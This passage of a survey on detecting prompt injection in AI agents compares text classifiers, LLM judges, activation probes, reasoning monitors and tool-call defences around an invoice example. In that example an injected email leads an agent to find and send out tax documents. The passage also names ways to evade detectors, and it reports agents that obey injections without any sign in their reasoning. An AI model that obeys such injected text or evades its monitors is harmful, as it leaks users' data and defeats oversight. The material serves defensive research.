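Li and Liu also proposed a remedy. They fed a trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so each one the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had a model write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it correctly passed rose from 64% to 87%, and it caught slightly more attacks. The retrained classifier, InjecGuard, gave the same scores as PIGuard on every text Liu tried. The classifier that flagged the password confirmation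 had therefore been designed to avoid false alarms. Its developers had removed a bias about particular words, but short machine-written text triggered a different one.

More recent models do better on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite model flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0% and 2.7%. But NotInject contains single sentences, and real documents about security quote whole attacks. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports a test on 2,386 such documents, including white papers and write-ups of hacking exercises. A classifier based on word patterns flagged 51.9% of them, and the 22M version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. In Liu's test, that version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.3% of ordinary emails, web pages and software documentation.

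Raising the threshold cut the word-pattern classifier's false-positive rate to 12.3%, which is still high, and would have made the classifier miss more attacks. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), classifiers gave near-certain attack scores to harmless texts that used security vocabulary but contained no command, and no choice of threshold solved the problem. The classifiers can't reliably tell someone using an attack from someone discussing one. An operator whose users work in security will need to exempt trusted senders or send flagged documents to a second check.

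### Language models as judges

A general language model can perform that second check. Software gives it the user's request and the outside text, and asks whether the text is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. The answer may be a yes or no, a score or an explanation. Liu used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. Knowing the request should help, because whether an instruction to send a payment is suspicious depends on the task.

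Two small judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, caught 55% to 57% of AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than Prompt Guard 2, which isn't given the user's request. On BIPIA they caught only 8% to 15%. Many BIPIA attacks change how the assistant answers the user's own question, and Liu argues that a judge's prompt covers some attack goals and misses others. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, GPT-6 Astra was the best prompted model on all three text formats, but a specialised classifier with 0.8 billion parameters beat every prompted model on F1, a measure that combines the true positive rate with precision (the share of flagged cases that are real attacks). Liu's findings suggest checking whether the classifier keeps its lead on pages unlike those in the test.

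A separate check for injections can help even when the judge and the agent are the same model. *BrowseSafe++* found, across fifteen models, that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model correctly flagged it when its only job was detection.

Judges are slow and expensive. In Li and Liu's 2024 measurements, GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds per text, compared with 15 milliseconds for a small classifier. Newer judges take about a second, according to research cited in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026). Operators therefore often run a fast filter on every text and use a judge only on the texts the filter flags. Because real attacks are rare, most flagged texts will be false alarms.

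A judge also reads the attack text, so it faces the same risk as a model that summarises logs. Even if it has no tools and can answer only yes or no, it could follow a second instruction in the sixth invoice and approve the message.

### Comparing the model's state before and after reading

All of these detectors assess only the text, while activation detectors measure how the agent's own model responds to it. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The last token's activations reflect all the text so far, since the model uses them to predict what comes next.

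Abdelnabi and colleagues built a detector called TaskTracker, which looks for a change in these numbers. It has three steps:

1. Software gives the model the user's request inside a fixed template, which asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. It records the last token's activations and stops before the model writes an answer.
2. It repeats this with the request and the outside text together.
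3. It subtracts the first set of activations from the second and passes the difference to a simple classifier.

For layer *l*, the difference is

Δ*ₗ* = *hₗ*(*T*(request + outside text)) − *hₗ*(*T*(request))

where *T* is the template and *hₗ* gives the last token's activations at that layer. The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in Δ*ₗ* by a weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

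P(injection) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · Δ*ₗ* + *b*))

Training sets only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and leaves the language model unchanged.

The researchers assembled more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs, mostly from Wikipedia, and inserting a second task into some of the paragraphs. The inserted tasks used for training were harmless trivia questions and language exercises. The test set had hostile requests, coding tasks and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules). On six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best layers gave an AUROC of at least 0.99. The first layer did much worse. For Mistral 7B, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.999 in later layers. TaskTracker scored 0.996 in the comparison with Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard, higher than both. On the harder private set, its score fell to 0.934, below Prompt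 Shields, but rose to 0.989 after training on similar data.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Mixtral, an open model, to summarise harmless chat logs full of instructions from the original users. A second version of the detector, which measures how far the activations have moved, gave these logs an average distance of 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary harmless text and 1.57 for attacks. When the prompt strongly told the model to ignore instructions in the logs, the distance fell to 0.54. The detector therefore seems to respond to what the model treats as an instruction, which depends on the prompt as well as the text. Without a firm prompt, an email assistant that reads many requests between colleagues could trigger frequent false alarms.

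Distances were similar whether or not the model went on to carry out the inserted task, so an analyst can't use the score to tell which alerts were successful attacks. This limitation is acceptable for a filter that removes suspicious text.

The researchers tried to evade the detector by having the injected text claim to be part of the original task and by having it tell the model to lie about its new instructions, but neither method worked. Very long injections produced smaller distances, and the researchers thought these might evade the detector. Microsoft later ran LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant, with TaskTracker among the defences. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), only 0.8% of submissions in the first phase and 0.3% in the second succeeded completely. These figures cover all the defences together,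 so they don't show how much TaskTracker contributed. Kale and Vishwanath also cite research showing that attackers who know about an activation detector can optimise their text to make the activations look harmless.

### What later tests of activation detectors found

Kale and Vishwanath studied linear probes, which are simpler than TaskTracker because they apply a classifier to one set of activations without subtracting an earlier one. Researchers had reported AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 for probes on agents. The usual test compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with harmless moments in the same sessions. The attack moments therefore tend to come at particular points in a conversation and to follow longer tool results. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, with no access to the model, scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

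For a fairer test, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same formatting. Across six open models, standard probes at their default threshold flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the harmless notices. Adding such cases to the training data reduced these figures to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

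The probes did less well in applications that weren't in their training data. False alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the new probes caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting, while the standard probes caught 95%. An operator would have to adjust the threshold for each product. On some models, the new probes were no better than the standard ones.

These results don't directly refute TaskTracker, which compares two states with the same user request. Abdelnabi and colleagues also varied the length of the text to rule out that explanation. But their tests mostly used single questions and documents. The clean-twin comparison is a harder test, and any activation detector for agents should have to pass it.

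Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues published in 2025, uses a different internal signal. As a model processes a token, components called attention heads determine how much each earlier token contributes. Some heads focus on the user's request in normal use but shift towards an injected instruction when there is one. The detector monitors those heads and treats the shift as a sign of attack. An assistant has to attend to an invoice to summarise it, so a shift alone probably can't show that the assistant will follow instructions in the invoice.

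### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they act. A reasoning monitor is usually another language model that checks this text for signs that the agent has changed its goal. Agents sometimes write that they are sending money because a website told them to, which is easy to detect. LlamaFirewall includes an experimental reasoning monitor called AlignmentCheck, which receives the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, and its latest action and the reasoning behind it. Meta leaves out the tool results to make the monitor harder to attack, but an agent could still copy an injection into its own reasoning.

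AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 4 Maverick, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 2.9%. It also cut the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, a much larger drop than Prompt Guard 2 caused. Because AlignmentCheck reads actions as well as reasoning, these figures don't show how much reading the reasoning helped.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, asked when an agent decides to follow an injection. They replayed AgentDojo sessions until the agent had received the injected text, then let it continue several times from that point. They usually ran eight continuations with the model's reasoning switched off and four with it on, for 18,091 in all. If every continuation from one starting point ends the same way, the outcome was settled when the agent read the text; otherwise, it was settled later.

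To put a number on this, let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the agent obeys the injection from starting point *s*, and let *ȳ* be the overall rate at which it obeys. The share of the variation in outcomes that is fixed at reading is

*V* = Var[*p*(*s*)] / (*ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*))

Suppose an agent obeys injected instructions half the time overall. If it always obeys the instructions in one invoice and never obeys those in another, *V* is 1, and a detector could in principle predict every outcome as soon as the text arrives. If it obeys the instructions in each invoice in half of the runs, *V* is 0, and no detector could predict the outcome better than chance at that point.

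For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, *V* was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. The researchers then cut the reasoning short at several points and let the model finish it four times from each. In the banking tasks, where *V* was 0.66 with reasoning, the decision formed gradually as the model wrote, with the first 30% of the reasoning settling 36% of the remaining variation and the first 70% settling 62%.

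The title overstates this a little, because even with reasoning on, more than half of the variation for Qwen3-8B was already fixed when it read the injection. Turning reasoning on lowered *V* for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and probably for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left it at 0.25 for SmolLM3. Reasoning didn't always make agents safer. It lowered the rate at which Qwen3-8B obeyed the injection from 42% to 32%, but raised Gemini's from 62% to 80% and Nemotron's from 6% to 51%. These results all come from AgentDojo, and mostly from small models.

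Monitors differed in how well they could use the reasoning. Jia and colleagues estimated the best score any monitor could reach when telling apart runs from the same starting point. After 30% of the reasoning in the banking tasks, that limit was an AUROC of 0.78. GPT-4o scored 0.50, no better than guessing. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4-flash with reasoning came much closer, falling clearly short of the limit in only 3 of 18 comparisons. The researchers told these monitors what the injected instruction was, which a real monitor wouldn't know.

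Sometimes the text contained no warning. In one run, the agent's reasoning focused on an unclear request about last month's bill and never mentioned a password. The agent then changed the user's password, as the injection had asked, and did the same in all four continuations. Every monitor that read the reasoning scored this case near zero.

A "lookahead" monitor did catch it. The monitor lets the agent continue several times in a safe copy of its environment, and a judge examines the resulting tool calls. With GPT-5 as the judge, and without being told the injection, the monitor scored within 0.04 of the best possible score. Each continuation requires an extra run of the agent and a call to the judge, and the monitor also needs a convincing copy of the user's mailbox or bank. This is probably too expensive for every email but might be worthwhile before an agent handles large payments.

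### When to intervene

An operator can measure *V* for its own agent by running a few hundred test cases several times each. If *V* is high, checking text on arrival can reveal most of what can be known about whether the agent will obey an injection. A low *V* limits how well anyone can predict this, but scanning incoming text is still worthwhile because a filter can remove an injection without predicting whether the agent would obey it.

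When *V* is low, software also has time to act while the model is reasoning. It could pause the email assistant early and restate the user's request, or point out that the sixth invoice contains instructions of its own. Jia and colleagues suggest interventions like these but haven't tested them. Waiting gives the monitor more evidence but leaves less time to act. In the banking tasks, even the stronger monitors scored no more than 0.62 after 512 tokens of reasoning and reached about 0.81 only after 1,024, when the typical run had about 400 tokens left.

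The last check was the most accurate, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scoring between 0.97 and 1.00 when they judged the tool calls the agent actually made. Jia and colleagues point out that checking this late leaves no time to intervene. Software can solve this by holding a call until the judge has answered, though each sensitive action would then take longer.

### Who can use each kind of detector

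| Detector | Access required | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching, classifiers, judges | Outside text before the agent reads it | Operators that build their own application |
| Activation and attention detectors | The model's internal values as it runs | Model providers and operators that host an open model |
| Reasoning monitors | The full reasoning text | Model providers, hosts of open models and customers of services that reveal it |
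| Lookahead monitors | The ability to restart the agent partway through its reasoning, and a safe copy of its tools | Mostly model providers and hosts of open models |

An operator that reaches a closed model over the internet can usually look for injections only in the text. Jia and colleagues couldn't read Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, but they could still measure *V* by running the model repeatedly. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running a small open model alongside the closed one and reading the open model's activations. They didn't test this, and the two models may respond differently to the same invoice. Some customers benefit from internal detectors that the provider runs. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic applies injection probes to tool results across many of its products. The customer then depends on the provider to set the threshold and report what it finds.

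A company that buys a finished email assistant may only be able to scan messages on its own mail server before the assistant opens them. Even monitors with access to the model's full reasoning can miss an injection. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable, so monitors that worked on earlier models need retesting before anyone relies on them for this one.

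## Detecting actions that depart from the user's task

A monitor that can't read the model's reasoning can still check what the agent does. In the invoice example, the assistant searches for tax documents at step 4 and sends them out at step 5, six seconds later. Software that holds each tool call until a check has finished can stop either action before it does any harm.

The check needs a definition of expected behaviour that software can apply, and "serves the user's task" is too vague. Researchers have instead written rules about which calls an agent may make, compared each action with the user's request, analysed how the agent's calls depend on one another, or trained a detector on past sessions. Most of the tests below use AgentDojo's simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks.

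### Rules about tool calls

A rule can restrict which tools an agent uses, which arguments it gives them or the order in which it calls them. If the user has asked only for a summary, a rule could remove the email assistant's ability to send mail. A rule on arguments could allow messages only to addresses that the user has typed or saved. A rule on sequences needs to remember something about the session, for example:

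1. Every session starts as "clean".
2. When the assistant opens a message from an unknown outside sender, the session becomes "exposed" and stays that way.
3. In an exposed session, software refuses to send anything to an address that the user hasn't typed or saved.

The sixth invoice makes the session exposed at step 3, so software blocks the message at step 5. The search at step 4 goes through because this rule doesn't cover searches. Rules like these take almost no time to run, and an analyst can see exactly which condition failed, but they depend on the software having recorded who sent each message.

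Nobody can write rules by hand for every request a general assistant might get, so researchers have models write them. In the simplest version, called a tool filter, a model picks the tools that a request needs before the agent starts, and software removes the rest. For each task, the Progent system generates a policy that controls the agent's access to its tools, and updates it as results come in.

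*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these systems on AgentDojo. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 41% of the time, and the agent completed 73% of tasks when not under attack. The tool filter cut the attack success rate to 6%. Progent cut it to 2%, but the agent then completed only 64% of tasks. CaMeL, the design in which the model writes a fixed program before reading any outside text, stopped every attack, but task completion fell to 48%. The figures come from the developers of a rival system, so they deserve some caution.

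*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses in the tool filter. The model sometimes removes a tool that the task needs, and an attacker can design an attack around the tools that remain. If the user had asked the assistant to summarise the invoices and email the summary to a colleague, the assistant would have kept both its search and send tools, which are all the theft requires. A rule on recipients would still have stopped the theft. Progent updates its policy using tool results, so an attacker who controls a result might be able to influence the policy.

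Rules can also check what a tool returns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, suggest looking for unexpected fields, wrong data types and unusually long strings. A sentence in a field that should contain only "true" or "false" is a strong sign of tampering. These checks work best for structured results such as a bank balance, and are little help with an email, whose body can contain anything. The proposal comes from a position paper without experiments.

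### Asking a model whether an action serves the request

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, describe a monitor that uses a second model to compare the agent's actions with the user's goals. It works like this:

1. The model extracts every instruction from the user's messages and stores them as a list of goals, *T*.
2. It does the same for everything that follows, including the agent's plans, its tool calls and the results that come back. Its prompt tells it to include instructions that are only implied or sit inside other instructions.
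3. For each new instruction *e*, the model gives a score between 0 and 1 for how much *e* contributes to each goal *t*. Software adds up the scores:

   *S*(*e*) = Σ ContributesTo(*e*, *t*), over all goals *t* in *T*

4. If *S*(*e*) is 0, the instruction is misaligned. Software blocks a misaligned tool call and sends the agent a warning that repeats the user's goals, so that the agent can try again.

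In the invoice example, the only goal is to summarise the unread invoices. Searching for tax documents doesn't contribute to that goal, so Task Shield should block step 4. It could also flag the injected instruction earlier, at step 3, when it extracts it from the sixth message. The agent would still receive the message, but with a warning attached.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the monitor, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest AgentDojo attack tested from 47.7% to 2.1%. Under attack, the agent completed 69.8% of its users' tasks, up from 50.1%, because it no longer abandoned them for the attacker's. Task Shield was weakest in banking, where 6.3% of attacks still succeeded. The researchers ran each task only once, so small differences may be noise.

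The threshold of zero lets through unusual steps that help only a little, but also any attack that the model scores as slightly relevant. For example, the sixth invoice might include a claim that the assistant needs the tax documents to verify the totals. If the model gives that claim a score of even 0.1, the search goes ahead. An operator could raise the threshold, but Task Shield would then block more legitimate steps. Task Shield also needs a lot of computation, because a model has to extract and score the instructions in every message.

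AlignmentCheck, the LlamaFirewall monitor that Chennabasappa and colleagues describe, does a similar job with less information. It should catch step 4 too, because nothing in the user's request explains a search for tax documents. But it doesn't receive tool results, so it can't trace an unexpected step to its source. For instance, if the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list, AlignmentCheck receives a series of payments and purchases but not the list that explains them.

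### Running the agent again without the request

MELON doesn't need a model to judge relevance. If an agent is doing what its user asked, taking away the request should change what it does next. If it is following an injected instruction, taking away the request should make little difference. Zhu and colleagues therefore run the agent twice at each step:

original run: *A*ₜ₊₁ = π(user's task, earlier actions, tool results)

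masked run: *A*′ₜ₊₁ = π(neutral task, no earlier actions, tool results)

Here π is the agent and *A* is its next action. The neutral task is a prompt that normally requires no tools. MELON stores every tool call from the masked runs in a list, *H*. It then uses an embedding model φ, which turns text into a list of numbers, to compare each new call *c* from the original run with every stored call *h*. It raises an alert if, for any pair,

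φ(*c*) · φ(*h*) / (|φ(*c*)| |φ(*h*)|) > θ

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for nearly identical calls, and the operator sets the threshold θ.

By step 4 of the invoice example, both runs have the text of all six messages. The masked run has no request to summarise anything, but the sixth message still contains the instruction to find the tax documents. If the masked run makes that search, its call matches the one in the original run, and MELON raises an alert before any document is sent out.

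MELON stores the calls because the two runs may make the same call at different times. The original agent might finish the summary before following the attacker's instruction, while the masked agent has no other task and follows it immediately. Comparing only calls made at the same moment would miss the match.

A simpler design would raise an alert whenever the masked run made a tool call. Zhu and colleagues rejected it because many injections succeed in the masked run but fail in the original, and stopping the session would then interrupt a user whose agent had resisted the attack. An operator could still log those calls as evidence of an attempted attack.

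With an added defence that modifies the prompt, MELON cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0.32% with GPT-4o, which completed 68.7% of tasks. Its main drawback is that it needs an extra run of the model at every step. An obvious way to attack it is to write an instruction that applies only to an assistant summarising invoices. The masked run has no such task, so it might ignore the instruction and leave MELON with nothing to match.

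### Planning the calls in advance

*IPIGuard* (2025) describes an agent that plans its tool calls before it reads any outside text. The plan is a graph in which each node is a tool call with its arguments, and an arrow between two nodes means that the second call needs the first one's result. The graph has no loops, so it also gives an order for the calls. The agent often can't know an argument in advance, such as which messages a search will find, so it leaves it blank and fills it in from an earlier result.

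For the invoice request, the graph would contain a search for unread invoices, followed by a call that opens the messages found. The agent would then write the summary. The graph contains neither a search for tax documents nor an outgoing message, and software restricts any new call prompted by outside data. The attack should fail at step 4, whatever the sixth invoice contains.

As with CaMeL, this protection works only if the agent can plan the task before it sees the data. It also secures the choice of calls much better than the values filled into them.

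### Tracing the flow of data

AgentArmor lets the agent choose its actions freely and builds a graph from the trace as the session goes on. Before each tool call runs, software checks whether it would send data somewhere it shouldn't.

Building the graph is difficult because a trace lists events but doesn't show which of them caused a tool call. For each call, Wang and colleagues use a language model to read the earlier prompts and results and identify which ones led the agent to choose the tool and which supplied each argument. A registry adds effects missing from the trace. For example, a tool that copies a code repository also creates a folder on the user's machine, and that folder deserves the same suspicion as the repository.

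Each node then gets two labels, both low, medium or high. Confidentiality measures how secret the data is, and integrity measures how far the system can trust it. The registry fixes the labels of known data and tools. Any other node *v* takes its labels from the nodes *u* that feed into it:

confidentiality(*v*) = max confidentiality(*u*)

integrity(*v*) = min integrity(*u*)

A combination of secret and public data is therefore secret, and a combination of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. For every arrow from *u* to *v*, the software then checks that

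confidentiality(*u*) ≤ confidentiality(*v*) and integrity(*u*) ≥ integrity(*v*)

Nodes that inherit their labels pass automatically. Violations appear when data reaches a node whose labels the registry has fixed, such as an email-sending tool.

Suppose the registry gives the tax documents high confidentiality and the outside address low confidentiality. It also gives mail from strangers low integrity and the send tool high integrity. Step 5 then breaks both conditions, because it would send confidential documents to a public destination and an untrusted email led to the decision to send them. The confidentiality condition would catch the theft even if the model failed to detect the email's influence.

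On AgentDojo, AgentArmor cut the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while the agent's task completion rate without an attack fell only from 73% to 72%. In a separate test with nine kinds of attack on GPT-4o, it caught 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded and flagged about 2% of the harmless cases. It did worse with GPT-4o mini, catching 85% and flagging 8%. The paper's results vary somewhat, with an attack success rate for GPT-4o of 4% in one test and 5.2% in another.

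The small loss in task completion also doesn't reflect what happens during an attack. AgentArmor stops the whole session when it finds a violation, so in the test with nine attacks, GPT-4o completed only 48% of its users' tasks. In the invoice example, the user would avoid the theft but lose the summary. Most users would accept that, but an attacker who only wanted to disrupt a company could do so by sending everyone there an obvious injection.

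AgentArmor took 20.9 seconds to run, compared with 11.2 for Progent and 46.7 for CaMeL. Building AgentArmor's graph took about 70% of its runtime and checking the labels only about a second, so most of the delay comes from asking a model what caused what. That model also reads the attack text, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes could let attacks through.

### Labelling each step of a finished session

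Some detectors learn from examples what a hijacked session looks like. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) introduced one such detector, DriftNet, in September. It reads the log of a session and labels each step as benign, the point where an injection entered, a hijacked action, or an injection that the agent resisted.

DriftNet first turns the text of step *t* into a list of 768 numbers, *eₜ*, using an existing language model that training leaves unchanged. It adds four numbers, *wₜ*, that describe whether the action's arguments contain email or web addresses, and whether these are outside the user's known contacts and organisation. The result is

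*xₜ* = [*eₜ* ‖ *wₜ*]

where ‖ means that one list follows the other. A small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads all the steps together, so that its view of each step depends on those before and after it. One part of the network then estimates the probability that the whole session was compromised, and another labels the individual steps. The trained part has only about 1.8 million parameters, compared with billions in a typical language model judge.

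In the invoice example, DriftNet should label the opening of the sixth message as the injection point and the next two tool calls as hijacked. The final message is the easiest to recognise, because it goes to an address outside the user's contacts. But DriftNet has so far been trained and tested only on complete logs, and by the time the log is complete, the documents have already been sent. Its labels would still help an investigator decide which email to distrust and which actions to reverse. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running it on unfinished sessions, but they haven't tested this.

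DriftNet was trained on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions, and tested once on 1,722 sessions whose task templates didn't appear in the training data. It detected 98.5% of the successful attacks and found the exact injection point in 98.7%. It flagged 1.5% of the ordinary sessions and 2.9% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, such as one with a genuine security warning. It flagged none of the 218 sessions in which the agent had resisted an injection.

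A simple classifier using keywords and counts detected 90% of the attacks that took over the rest of a session. But it caught only 11% of those in which the agent obeyed the injection for a step or two and then recovered, and 17% of those in which the agent acted on it several steps later. DriftNet caught 98.6% and 93.2% of these two types, respectively. Reading the whole sequence helps detect attacks that leave most of a session looking normal.

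It's less clear how well this would carry over to real agents. One language model wrote all the sessions, both harmless and attacked, and none had more than 11 steps. Sessions set in the same fictional company also tended to fall into the same category. A lookup table that used only the company's identity got 86.9% of verdicts right, compared with 55.0% for always giving the most common answer. DriftNet's text input contains names and addresses, so it may have learned some of these associations. The associations can't explain how it finds the right step within a session, so the step labels are the stronger result.

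DriftNet assigned a probability below 0.12 to 11 of the 12 attacks it missed, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have caught them. In most of the misses, the agent had done something internal, such as freezing a card or moving an email to a folder, so there was no outside address to signal an attack. Nine of the 12 missed attacks had no readable instruction at the supposed injection point, which suggests that errors in the synthetic data partly caused the misses.

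### Predicting an unsafe action

ProbGuard tries to act before a session goes wrong. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, reduce an agent's situation to a few true-or-false facts chosen by an expert. Each possible combination of facts is a state. Software counts how often past sessions moved from one state to another and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The estimated probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is

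*P*(*j* | *i*) = (*nᵢⱼ* + α) / (*nᵢ* + *kᵢ*α)

where *nᵢⱼ* is the number of observed moves from *i* to *j*, *nᵢ* is the number of all moves out of *i*, and *kᵢ* is the number of states that can possibly follow *i*. The constant α, usually 1, stops the model from treating a possible move as impossible just because nobody has seen it yet. From these probabilities, software calculates the chance that the session will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold θ.

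Nobody has tested ProbGuard on prompt injection, but the invoice example shows how it might work. Suppose the records contain 1,000 sessions in which the assistant read a stranger's email. In 10 of these it then gathered private documents, and in 4 of those 10 it sent the documents outside, which the operator counts as unsafe. The other sessions ended safely. With α = 1, the chance of sending documents out after gathering them is (4 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 42%. The chance of gathering them after reading the email is (10 + 1) / (1,000 + 2), or about 1.1%. The probability of staying safe is therefore 99.5% after the assistant reads the invoice and 58% after it searches for tax documents. With θ at 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene only after the search.

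ProbGuard is limited by the facts that the expert chooses, so this would also interrupt a user who had asked the assistant to send those documents to an accountant, unless one of those facts recorded whether the user had asked for it.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on household robots and self-driving cars. In simulated household tasks, where the danger might be an unattended stove, the agent behaved unsafely 40.6% of the time without ProbGuard. With θ at 0.9, stopping the agent cut this to 2.6% but also reduced task completion from 59.4% to 10.4%. Warning the agent instead of stopping it was a better compromise, with 14.1% unsafe behaviour and 47.7% of tasks completed.

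In the driving tests with θ at 0.7, ProbGuard warned of collisions or traffic violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.5 it wrongly flagged 75% of the safe scenarios. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead. The researchers built each model from only 30 sessions, far fewer than their mathematical guarantee of accuracy requires. The delay was about a tenth of a second for cars and under 50 milliseconds for household agents.

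### Scoring what the agent has written

ProjGuard is for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *ProjGuard*, take all the text that the agent has written so far in a session and convert its word counts into a list of 2,048 numbers. A formula fitted to labelled sessions reduces the list to one number, *z*. If *c*₀ is the average value of *z* for safe sessions and *c*₁ is the average for unsafe ones, the risk score is

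ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(|*z* − *c*₀| − |*z* − *c*₁|)))

The score rises above 0.5 when *z* is closer to the unsafe average. ProjGuard raises an alert above 0.6, which requires *z* to be closer to the unsafe average by at least 0.41 when α = 1. A second, often stronger model then proposes the next action based on the screen and the task.

If an email assistant asked to summarise invoices wrote about finding and forwarding tax documents, ProjGuard's score might exceed the threshold. If the assistant found and forwarded the documents without mentioning it, ProjGuard would have little evidence of the departure, because the score uses neither the tool results nor the screen.

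Contreras and colleagues tested ProjGuard on injections from OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks. It reduced the share of unsafe sessions from 16% to 3% and raised task completion from 59% to 65%. Consulting the second model at every step gave similar results, with 2% of sessions unsafe and 66% of tasks completed, but needed 708 model calls per task instead of 6. Calculating the score takes less than a millisecond, so nearly all of the added delay comes after an alert.

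These figures measure the monitor and the second model together. With GPT-5.2 as the agent and the same monitor, the share of unsafe sessions ranged from 3% to 13% depending on which model took over after an alert. Contreras and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, so it's hard to know how good the alerts were. The test sessions were variations on the same 50 tasks used to fit the formula, so ProjGuard may have learned phrases that recur across the variations. Only 14 of the 196 sessions used for fitting were unsafe. In a test on 50 tasks from another collection, RiosWorld, 4% of sessions were unsafe without refitting, which is encouraging, though the test was small.

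### Comparing the results

| Method | Test | Successful attacks or unsafe sessions | Tasks completed | False alarms and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo injections | 41% → 2% | 73% → 64% | 11-second runtime |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo injections | 41% → 0% | 73% → 48% | 47-second runtime |
| Task Shield | AgentDojo injections | 47.7% → 2.1% | 50.1% → 69.8% (under attack) | Extra model calls for every message |
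| AlignmentCheck | AgentDojo injections | 17.6% → 2.9% | 47.7% → 43.1% | Extra model calls |
| MELON with prompt defence | AgentDojo injections | 0.3% with the defence | 68.7% with the defence | One extra run of the model per step |
| AgentArmor | AgentDojo injections | 41% → 3% | 73% → 72% | About 2% of harmless cases flagged with GPT-4o; 21-second runtime |
| DriftNet | Synthetic injections like its training data | Detected 98.5% of attacks | Doesn't intervene | 1.5% of ordinary sessions flagged; tested on finished logs |
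| ProbGuard, with warnings | Household hazards, no injections | 40.6% → 14.1% | 59.4% → 47.7% | False alarms measured only for driving; under 50 milliseconds |
| ProjGuard | OS-Harm injections, mostly like its training data | 16% → 3% | 59% → 65% | No false positive rate; under a millisecond before an alert |

The results in each row come from different models and attacks, so a lower attack success rate doesn't by itself make one method better than another. It's safer to compare the change within each row. Progent and CaMeL, for example, lose much more usefulness than AgentArmor for a slightly lower attack success rate.

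An operator could run rules on every call and add a judge or a masked run for calls that send data, spend money or delete something, where a few seconds' delay matters less than a mistake.

### An attack that stays within the task

Stealing tax documents is easy to detect because it has nothing to do with summarising invoices. Detection is harder if the user asks the assistant to pay the sixth invoice and an attacker has replaced the supplier's account number with their own, because the assistant makes a payment as asked and only the destination is wrong.

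Task Shield would probably allow the payment, since paying the invoice contributes directly to the user's goal. AlignmentCheck doesn't receive the invoice as input, and would have little basis for judging the account number if it did. IPIGuard's graph would include a payment with the account number left blank, and the agent would follow the plan by filling it in from the attacker's invoice.

MELON's result depends on how the attacker wrote the invoice. If the invoice only lists a false account number, the masked run has no instruction to follow and probably makes no payment, so MELON finds no match. If the invoice tells the reader to pay that account, the masked run may make the same payment and trigger an alert. But many honest invoices also tell the reader to pay a particular account, so they may trigger alerts too.

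AgentArmor can trace the account number back to an untrusted email, but the account number in every genuine emailed bill also comes from one. A strict policy would therefore block all emailed bills, while a lenient one would let the fraudulent bill through. DriftNet caught 98.7% of the AgentDrift attacks labelled as changing a parameter, but its features look for unfamiliar email and web addresses, not bank account numbers. ProbGuard could catch the change only if an expert had included a fact about whether the account was familiar. ProjGuard would find nothing unusual, because the agent would still be writing about paying an invoice, which is its task.

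A simple rule works better than any of these. Software can compare the account number with the one in the company's supplier records and, if they differ, hold the payment until someone has phoned the supplier on a known number. The rule works without detecting the injection, but it needs a trusted record to compare against, which won't exist for a first payment to a new supplier.

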